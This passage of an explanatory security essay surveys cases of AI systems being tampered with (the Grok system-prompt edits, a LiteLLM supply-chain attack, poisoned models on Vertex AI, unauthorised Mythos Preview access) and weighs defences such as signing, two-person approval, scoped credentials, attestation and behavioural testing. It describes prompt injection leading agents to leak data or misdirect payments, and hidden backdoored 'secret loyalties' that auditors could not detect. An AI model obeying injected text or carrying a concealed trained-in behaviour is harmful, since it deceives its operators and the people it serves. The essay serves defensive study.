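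Ordinary software sometimes confuses data with commands too, as Lilli's server reportedly did with the names of search fields. Developers can fix that kind of flaw by keeping the two apart, but current language models have no comparable barrier between them.

### Ten minutes at each console

Suppose an intruder has ten minutes at the console of a substation with 40 breakers. The console offers 80 commands, one to open and one to close each breaker. If each command takes five seconds, the intruder can open all 40 breakers in 200 seconds and still have time for 80 more commands.

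Forty breakers, each open or closed, have 2⁴⁰ possible combinations (about 1.1 trillion). Engineers can still estimate the largest local outage without studying them all, because it is the loss of everything the substation supplies. In Ukraine, this averaged at most about 8,300 customers per substation. An intruder might do longer-lasting harm by switching breakers on and off repeatedly until equipment failed. Attacking several important substations at once could also cause failures to spread through the grid, as Langner warned.

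The electricity company can reduce the number of commands available at each workstation by giving it control of only one area, as SANS and E-ISAC suggest. If the company split the substation evenly between two workstations, an intruder at one would have 40 commands instead of 80. SANS and E-ISAC also suggest requiring operators to confirm each action in the software, but they expect attackers to respond by sending commands directly to the equipment.

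Now suppose the intruder has ten minutes at the console of an AI agent at the insurance company. The agent has only two tools, one for sending emails and one for making payments, while the substation had 80 commands. But the intruder can choose the wording and recipients of the emails, and the amount and destination of each payment.

The possible loss therefore depends on what the company allows the tools to do. The table is based on an agent that can make one payment every ten seconds. The model and console are the same in every row, and only the payment permissions differ. The last column covers a case in which the intruder leaves an instruction to continue the payments and nobody notices for 30 days.

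| Payment permissions | Largest loss in ten minutes | Largest loss in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Up to €5,000 per payment, with no daily limit | €300,000 | Everything in the account |
| Up to €5,000 per payment and €50,000 per day | €50,000 | €1.5 million |
| The same limits, with payments only to approved recipients | €50,000, but only to those recipients | €1.5 million, but only to those recipients |
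| A second person must approve every payment | Only what that person approves by mistake | Only what that person approves by mistake |

These limits hold only if the intruder cannot change them. If the agent's console also controls its payment permissions, the intruder might start by removing the daily limit, so the bank or a separate payment system would have to enforce that limit.

The loss from emails is harder to cap. The intruder could have the agent email every policyholder a new account number for premium payments. A limit on recipients would reduce the number of people at risk, but the loss would also depend on how many of them believed the message and paid. Even if the company corrected the prompt the same day, it could not recall the emails already sent.

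The same permissions would limit someone who influenced the agent without reaching the console. A strong login would keep the intruder out, but it wouldn't prevent a claimant's letter from leading the agent to make a payment. The daily limit would apply to that payment just as it would to one the intruder ordered.

### Where the contrast is weaker

Stuxnet shows that an attack on fixed-sequence machines can also last a long time and stay hidden. The altered programs ran without further instructions, because the computers used to program the controllers were unlikely to have an internet connection. Langner concludes that the attackers could not have called the attack off. In August 2010, Iran blocked the attackers' access to the servers that monitored Stuxnet, but the infected controllers could have continued the attack on their own.

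During the pressure attack, Stuxnet recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop, so both the operators' screens and the automatic alarms received false information. Langner found that the speed attack used a simpler method, although many accounts say it also replayed recorded readings. It suspended the plant's own program, which normally updated the speed stored in the controller's memory. Any screen that read the speed from that memory would have kept showing the old, normal value.

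According to Symantec, Stuxnet also concealed its changes to the programs by intercepting requests to read from or write to a controller. An engineer who inspected the program from an infected computer would therefore not have seen the malicious code.

An operator of either kind of system may need evidence that does not pass through the compromised equipment. Staff at Natanz could have heard 164 centrifuges slow almost to a stop and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection. The owner of an AI model can compare the model's payments with the bank's records or send it test questions by a route that avoids the gateway.

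Repair can be more certain for a controller than for an AI model. Engineers at Natanz could have reloaded the original programs from a clean computer, and they could have checked that computer for Stuxnet by searching for one file name. A company can restore its model just as exactly, but only if it kept a clean copy.

Limiting what an agent can do can also shrink the difference in the range of commands. The insurance company could let its agent choose only from ten standard emails and pay only invoices that staff had already approved. The agent's actions would then come from a finite list, like the substation's. This would prevent the agent from inventing a bank account or writing a threatening letter, but text in a letter it read could still lead it to choose the wrong email or pay at the wrong time. The company would also lose much of the flexibility it bought the agent for.

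Some machines neither follow a fixed sequence nor run an AI model. In May 1999, NASA tested a program called Remote Agent on the space probe Deep Space 1. Instead of a complete list of timed commands, the program received goals, such as taking certain pictures or running the engine for a certain period. One part scheduled activities to meet the goals, another turned the schedule into detailed commands, and a third diagnosed faults by comparing sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft. When the team simulated a camera that would not switch off, Remote Agent made a new plan.

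The software was less predictable than a timed list of commands because its controllers did not choose every step. During the first run, a timing error stopped it from switching off the engine as planned, and the team had to end the run early. A shorter run three days later completed the experiment's remaining objectives.

However, Remote Agent planned according to explicit rules and did not take instructions in ordinary language. A picture or sensor reading could change its plan but not give it a new goal. Authenticating messages from Earth would therefore have protected it almost as well as it protects a spacecraft that follows a timed list of commands. Authentication would protect a language model less well, even one that could not plan for itself.

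## What the cases share, and which defences would have stopped them

The seven cases differ in who acted and how much control they gained. Only the Grok case included a confirmed change to what a model told its users. In the table, "control possible" means what the access would have allowed, whether or not anyone used it that way.

| Case | Route in | Who acted | Control gained | Control possible | How it came to light |
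|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | Permission to edit the system prompt; in May 2025, a way around review | An employee in February; someone xAI did not name in May | Changing instructions | The same, with edits much harder to notice | Users saw the instruction or its effects |
| Lilli | An interface with no login and an SQL injection flaw | CodeWall's AI agent | Reading the database, by CodeWall's account | Changing instructions, if the flaw let outsiders write to the prompts | CodeWall reported it |
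| LiteLLM | Malicious releases published with stolen credentials | TeamPCP | Stolen keys, some of which would let a thief use models | All five kinds on an infected gateway, including sending requests to a different model | A researcher's machine crashed |
| Ray | A dashboard with no login | At least two criminal groups | Running programs, mostly to mine cryptocurrency | All five kinds, if the cluster served a model | Oligo's researchers found the attacks |
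| Vertex AI | A malicious model with too much access; later, a predictable storage name | Unit 42, in its own tests | Copying models and, in 2026, replacing one during upload | The same against a real customer | Unit 42 published its tests |
| Claude Mythos Preview | A contractor's permission and a guessed address | A contractor's worker and a Discord group | Using the model | Using it for attacks, and perhaps using other unreleased models | A source told Bloomberg |
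| Anthropic and the Pentagon | None shown | Nobody; the Pentagon feared its vendor | None shown | Training in unwanted behaviour before delivery, or withholding new versions | The Pentagon raised it in a contract dispute |

None of these routes required a jailbreak or a prompt injection. Even on Vertex AI, where a model file could carry the attack, the harm came from ordinary program code in the file. Moia and colleagues observe that systems built on language models inherit the weaknesses of other software, and mention faults in open-source components that exposed ChatGPT users' names and payment addresses.

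Many of the people and programs involved had more access than their work required. An interface for saving searches reportedly gave access to Lilli's whole database, a security scanner ran where it could read LiteLLM's publishing credentials, and a deployed model on Vertex AI could read other models' files. Ray is an exception because it did not check permissions at all. Grok may be another, if the people who changed its prompt edited prompts as part of their jobs.

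In every case except the Pentagon dispute, the first public account came from outsiders such as users, researchers or journalists. Companies' own monitoring may work more often than this suggests, since a company that catches an intruder early may never tell anyone. Microsoft, for example, says it discovered that Storm-2139 was using Microsoft customers' keys.

### Required logins and private networks

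A login makes the server check a credential before it handles a request, and then check what that account may do. On a private network, the operator's firewall drops outside connections before they reach the login. An operator needs both because either can fail. In June 2026 researchers reported a way to skip LiteLLM's login. A malicious web page could reach Ray even on a laptop that accepted no outside connections.

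Either measure would have stopped the campaigns against open Ray clusters. Requiring a login on Lilli's 22 open interfaces would have kept out CodeWall's agent, which had no password, but an employee could still have exploited the injection flaw.

Neither measure would have prevented the changes to Grok or the use of Mythos Preview, because the people involved had valid permission or used someone else's. In Unit 42's scenario for Vertex AI, an employee deploys the poisoned model. Companies likewise installed the malicious LiteLLM releases themselves, behind their own firewalls. A firewall that also limited outgoing connections to approved addresses could have stopped the malware from sending out the secrets it collected.

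*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) goes further, with draft rules that bar developers' most sensitive systems from connecting to outside networks. A developer could do internal research on a network isolated in this way, but Grok could not answer posts on X from it.

### Two-person approval of changes

Suppose an engineer wants to change the insurance assistant's system prompt. She saves the new text as a proposal, and a colleague compares it with the old one. If he approves, a deployment program makes exactly that text live. This works only if the deployment program alone can write to the live prompt, the engineer cannot approve her own proposal, and any later edit cancels the approval.

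*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends a similar rule for new models, with an independent check that the deployed model is the approved one. It also recommends recording who approved the model, what tests it went through and how it should behave.

This rule would probably have caught the February edit to Grok, which the employee made without asking anyone. xAI already had a review process in May, but someone bypassed it, so only a technical block on direct edits would have helped. Review would have helped less in July, because xAI itself had approved one of the new lines.

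An approval page would not have protected Lilli's prompts from someone who could write directly to the database behind it. TeamPCP bypassed LiteLLM's release process by uploading its packages directly to PyPI, so a second person would have had to approve the release there. On Vertex AI, a reviewer would probably have approved the poisoned model because it looked ordinary. Requiring approval for every job on a Ray cluster would stop strangers but make the cluster tedious to use, and a login would stop them with less effort. The Mythos group did not change anything in production, so there was no change to approve. The Pentagon already approved each version of Claude, which protected it from surprise updates but not from faults its tests might miss.

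Requiring approval can slow emergency fixes. A company can reduce the delay by letting one person stop the assistant or restore an approved version, while requiring a second person to approve anything new. Under that rule, one engineer could have switched Grok off in July 2025 as soon as the posts appeared. A malicious insider could also shut the service down, but users would notice the outage quickly and staff could reverse it.

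Restoring an old version can be riskier. xAI blamed the July posts on an update that brought back old instructions, so a company also has to withdraw approval from versions it no longer considers safe.

### Signing prompts and weights

A digital signature lets an application reject a prompt or model that nobody approved. After approval, a signing program computes the file's fingerprint, a short code that changes if even one character does. It then uses a private key to produce the signature

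σ = Sign(k, H(f))

where f is the approved file, H computes the fingerprint and k is the private key. When the application loads a file f′, it computes H(f′) and uses a matching public key to check whether σ fits. If an intruder has changed 2% to 3% in the bank's valuation prompt, the check fails and the application refuses to load it. The public key can check signatures but can't create them, so stealing it does not help the intruder.

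An outdated prompt would still have a valid signature, so the signed file should contain a version number, and the application should accept only the current version. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that an attacker can tamper with code as well as weights, so operators also need to sign the program that runs the model.

A check made when a model is loaded misses anything that happens afterwards. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe an intruder with full control of a serving machine who rewrites the system prompt in its memory. They suggest watching for programs that try to attach to the running model. Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly comparing the weights in service with the approved fingerprint. That comparison doesn't work during training, when the weights keep changing.

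Signing could have blocked an edit to Lilli's prompts, though it would not have stopped people reading the messages. It would also have exposed the swapped file in Unit 42's 2026 test if the customer had signed the model before uploading it and Google's service had checked the signature. But an employee who trusted a poisoned model would have signed it. On a Ray cluster, checking signatures would catch overwritten model files but not changes to the running engine. Users who accepted only signed LiteLLM packages would have been safe in March, unless the attackers had also stolen the signing key.

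A signature would not have stopped the Mythos group, because they altered no files. It also does not show what a developer trained into a model before signing it. Banerjee and Aarne cite an Anthropic experiment in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models with up to 13 billion weights.

Signing also fails if one administrator holds the private key and can edit the program that checks signatures. A company can divide these powers, for example by giving the key to the release team and control of the checking program to the security team. At xAI, permission to edit Grok's prompt would then not have been enough to deploy new text, although two people could still have conspired to do so.

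The public key needs protection too, because anyone who replaces it can make the application trust their own signatures. LiteLLM recommends that users of its signed Docker images fetch the key from a specific commit. They can also fetch it by release tag, but this relies on rules that prevent anyone from moving the tag to different code. TeamPCP moved tags in this way when it attacked Trivy.

### Short-lived credentials of narrow scope

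To get a short-lived credential, a program proves its identity to an issuing service. The service returns a token that lists the permitted actions, the files or models they apply to, and when the token expires. The server checks all three on every request.

Someone who steals a one-hour token at a random moment has on average 30 minutes to use it. Such short-lived tokens might have stopped the series of attacks that led to LiteLLM, because TeamPCP could still use its access to Trivy weeks after the original theft. They would be less useful against the backdoor TeamPCP installed, because malware that stays on a machine may be able to request new tokens as the real program does.

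A token with narrow scope limits what a thief can do before it expires. Red Canary's *Threats to AI infrastructure* describes an attack in which malicious text on GitHub led an AI agent to leak private data. The agent had one token for both public and private projects. With a token for only the public projects, it could not have read the private data.

The scope of a credential matters in more of the cases than its expiry does. A service account limited to its own files would have prevented the copying on Vertex AI. If Lilli's search interface had been able to write only to the table of searches, an intruder could not have used it to edit prompts. LiteLLM's developers could have kept their publishing credentials out of the part of the pipeline that ran the scanner. Narrow scope might also have stopped the Mythos group. A short expiry alone would have done little in that case, because the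 contractor's worker could have kept renewing the credential.

These limits would not have stopped someone whose job included editing Grok's prompt, and they would not have protected Ray, which did not require a credential.

Red Canary, a security company, also advises businesses to send all requests to models through a central gateway, and names LiteLLM as an example. Because a gateway holds so many keys, a company that follows this advice should give the gateway its own credentials, with limited permissions.

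### Separate stores for instructions and user data

An operator can keep system prompts in one database and users' messages in another. The application can read the prompt database, but only the deployment program can write to it. A flaw in a search page then exposes at most the messages. Records of employees' permissions also belong in a separate store.

Lilli is the clearest case for this defence, which would have removed the danger of rewritten prompts there, if that danger was real. It would not have helped with Grok, whose prompt was changed by someone with permission, or on a compromised gateway or Ray machine, where the instructions and messages arrive together. It also does not prevent prompt injection.

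### Customer approval of vendor access

A vendor's engineers sometimes need to enter a customer's system to repair it. If the customer must approve each repair session, the engineers have no permanent access. An engineer requests a particular permission and gives a reason, and someone at the customer approves or refuses. If they approve, the system opens access for a limited time and records what the engineer does.

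The Pentagon could have used such records to test Anthropic's claim that it had no access to deployed models. The records would not have addressed the later argument about hidden behaviour introduced in training. In the Mythos case, Anthropic was the customer, and it could have required its own approval before a contractor's account could use each new model. This might have stopped the group, but not if Anthropic had already approved the worker for Mythos Preview.

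Vendors also reach customers through software updates. A customer that pins its software versions can wait a day or more before accepting new ones, though urgent security fixes need a faster process. PyPI removed the malicious LiteLLM releases within hours, so a one-day wait would have avoided them.

None of this would have affected the Grok, Lilli or Ray cases, because they did not depend on a vendor's access. Approval is also weaker when the vendor both hosts the model and runs the approval system.

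### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation lets a customer check what software a machine is running without relying on its administrator. The manufacturer puts a secret key in a chip. As the machine starts, the chip records the fingerprints of the programs being loaded. The customer sends a new random number each time, so that an intruder cannot reuse an old answer, and the chip signs it along with the fingerprints. If the fingerprints match the approved software, the customer releases the key that decrypts the weights. An administrator who had removed the signature check from the serving program would have changed its fingerprint and would not get the decryption key.

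Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to do this and to run only signed code, but they find that current products fall short. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, some protections still depend on the computer's main processor. Commercial chips are not designed to resist someone with physical access, and they cannot stop an attacker from leaking data by combining operations that the chip allows individually. Developers have to raise these problems with manufacturers early, because new hardware features take years to develop.

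Attestation could have protected a Ray machine that served only one approved model, but it is harder to use on a general-purpose cluster, which has to accept new programs constantly. It could also support Anthropic's claim that the Pentagon's machines contained no remote switch. It would not have detected the changes to Grok's prompt, or an edit to Lilli's, unless the chip also measured the prompt. If an operator had approved the malicious LiteLLM release or the poisoned model on Vertex AI, they would have passed attestation because their fingerprints would have matched. The Mythos group apparently used a genuine service, which would have passed as well.

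### Logs and rollback

A useful log records who changed a prompt or model, when, and the text or fingerprint before and after. The system sends a copy to storage that its own administrators can't erase, and alerts someone to any unexpected change. Zhang and colleagues suggest an alert whenever an account other than the authorised build system adds a model to the registry or moves a version label. They wrote a position paper and did not test how many attacks such alerts would catch.

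After an alert, staff cancel the intruder's credentials, restore the last approved version and recheck the answers users received while the altered version was running. Acting quickly leaves far fewer answers to correct. At Lilli's rate of about 690 requests an hour, an edit that spoiled one reply in 100 would produce about seven bad replies in an hour and about 5,000 in a month.

Logs would not have prevented any of the seven cases. They could have reduced how long the changes to Grok lasted, and McKinsey could have used them to check whether anyone had edited Lilli's prompts, and Anthropic to see what the Mythos group asked for. Rollback does not undo a theft. Zhang and colleagues also warn that logs can leak data, for example if they store a customer's card number in readable form. Operators need to remove such details and restrict who can read the rest.

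### How much 300 test conversations can find

An owner who suspects tampering can also test the model's behaviour. The arithmetic is the same as for the Pentagon's tests of Claude. If a change affects a fraction q of conversations, the probability that it appears at least once in n random tests is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. The table gives the results for 300 tests. Its last column assumes 500,000 requests a month, each treated as one conversation.

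| Conversations affected | Chance of appearing in 300 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance | Conversations affected each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | About 300 | 5,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | About 3,000 | 500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | About 30,000 | 50 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | About 300,000 | 5 |

An intruder targeting one company or one claimant may need only those five conversations. The figures are also optimistic, because they assume that testers recognise every bad answer. If testers notice only half of the bad answers, the chance of finding a change that affects one conversation in 100 falls from 95% to 78%.

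Choosing questions deliberately works better when the owner knows what to protect, as with the nightly test question for the bank's valuation assistant.

Hidden behaviours with unknown triggers are much harder to find. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* reports that Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained Qwen-2.5 models to favour a particular party under certain conditions. Auditors with realistic access, who could only question the models, could not tell them from unaltered ones. Asking the models directly never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew its general form. Banerjee and Aarne recommend also examining the weights and training data, which can reveal some behaviours that questioning misses.

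### Reporting on insiders

Some insiders need broad access to do their jobs, so a developer can't remove it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly tell regulators how they manage the risk this creates. It includes a reporting template designed to fit laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice for AI developers, all of which leave companies considerable freedom over what to report.

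For insiders, a company would report on three things:

- **Means:** how much more harm a person could do with the internal model than with public ones, including with versions that lack the usual safeguards.
- **Motive:** how the company vets people for high-risk roles, and how often staff break security rules.
- **Opportunity:** how many employees and contractors can question a model, fine-tune it or reach its weights, and what monitoring and approval rules apply to them.

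The company would file a report when it began using a substantially riskier model internally. It would update the report within 14 days if new evidence undermined its case for safety, and otherwise every three months. The section on insiders would go to regulators confidentially, because a malicious employee could use the details to avoid detection.

Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview internally since 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model. A report from that period would have had to include the number of contractors with access, which might have prompted the company or a regulator to ask whether they all needed it. The number alone would not have revealed that a worker was sharing access.

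The proposal would do less about an incident like Grok's, because it covers internal systems that are riskier than anything the developer has released, and changing a system prompt would not by itself require a new report. Not requiring a report makes sense for routine edits, but a company would need a separate rule for prompts that affect millions of people.

Delaney and colleagues accept that reports can't replace technical safeguards and are useful only if regulators can assess them. They also note that even leading developers admit they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said its current security standard does not cover such insiders.

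### RAND's security levels and their successors

In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which set out five levels of protection against theft. The report covers 38 types of attack by groups ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists some of these attacks, including bribery, vendors with access to information, and access that the organisation itself has approved. The last two resemble what reportedly happened with Mythos Preview.

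RAND's security levels were a useful start, but protection against theft does not necessarily prevent tampering. Thiergart and colleagues would physically limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At one megabyte a second, copying a 671-gigabyte model would take nearly eight days. The limit would not stop an intruder from changing one digit in a system prompt, because that requires sending hardly any data. Banerjee and Aarne argue that there is still no framework for tampering as detailed as RAND's for theft.

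In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues published a preliminary standard for the highest security level that extends beyond theft to tampering and disruption. They want developers to be ready to adopt it by 2028 or 2029. The standard assumes attackers comparable to 1,000 experts with years to work and up to $1 billion. To guard against insiders, it proposes five grades of vetting and authorisation by two people for critical operations, though its drafters are unsure whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help.

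RAND has also extended its own work in two 2026 reports. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies five levels to the know-how behind models, which an employee can give away in a short conversation. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes buildings designed to protect trained models in use, with links that carry data in only one direction. It addresses manipulation and misuse as well as theft, so it is more relevant to these seven cases.

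### When the owner approves the harmful change

None of these access controls can stop an owner who wants the harmful change. A second reviewer may work for the owner, and the signing program will sign whatever the company approves. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior executives can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence their reviewers.

Requiring agreement from someone outside the company can make an owner's orders harder to follow without question. An independent auditor could give one of the two approvals, or a customer could insist on testing each version before installing it, as the Pentagon did. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest that governments buy models from several developers and use them to check one another's work.

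Owners can usually dismiss an auditor or stop selling to a demanding customer, so an outside approval lasts only as long as a contract or law obliges the owner to keep it.
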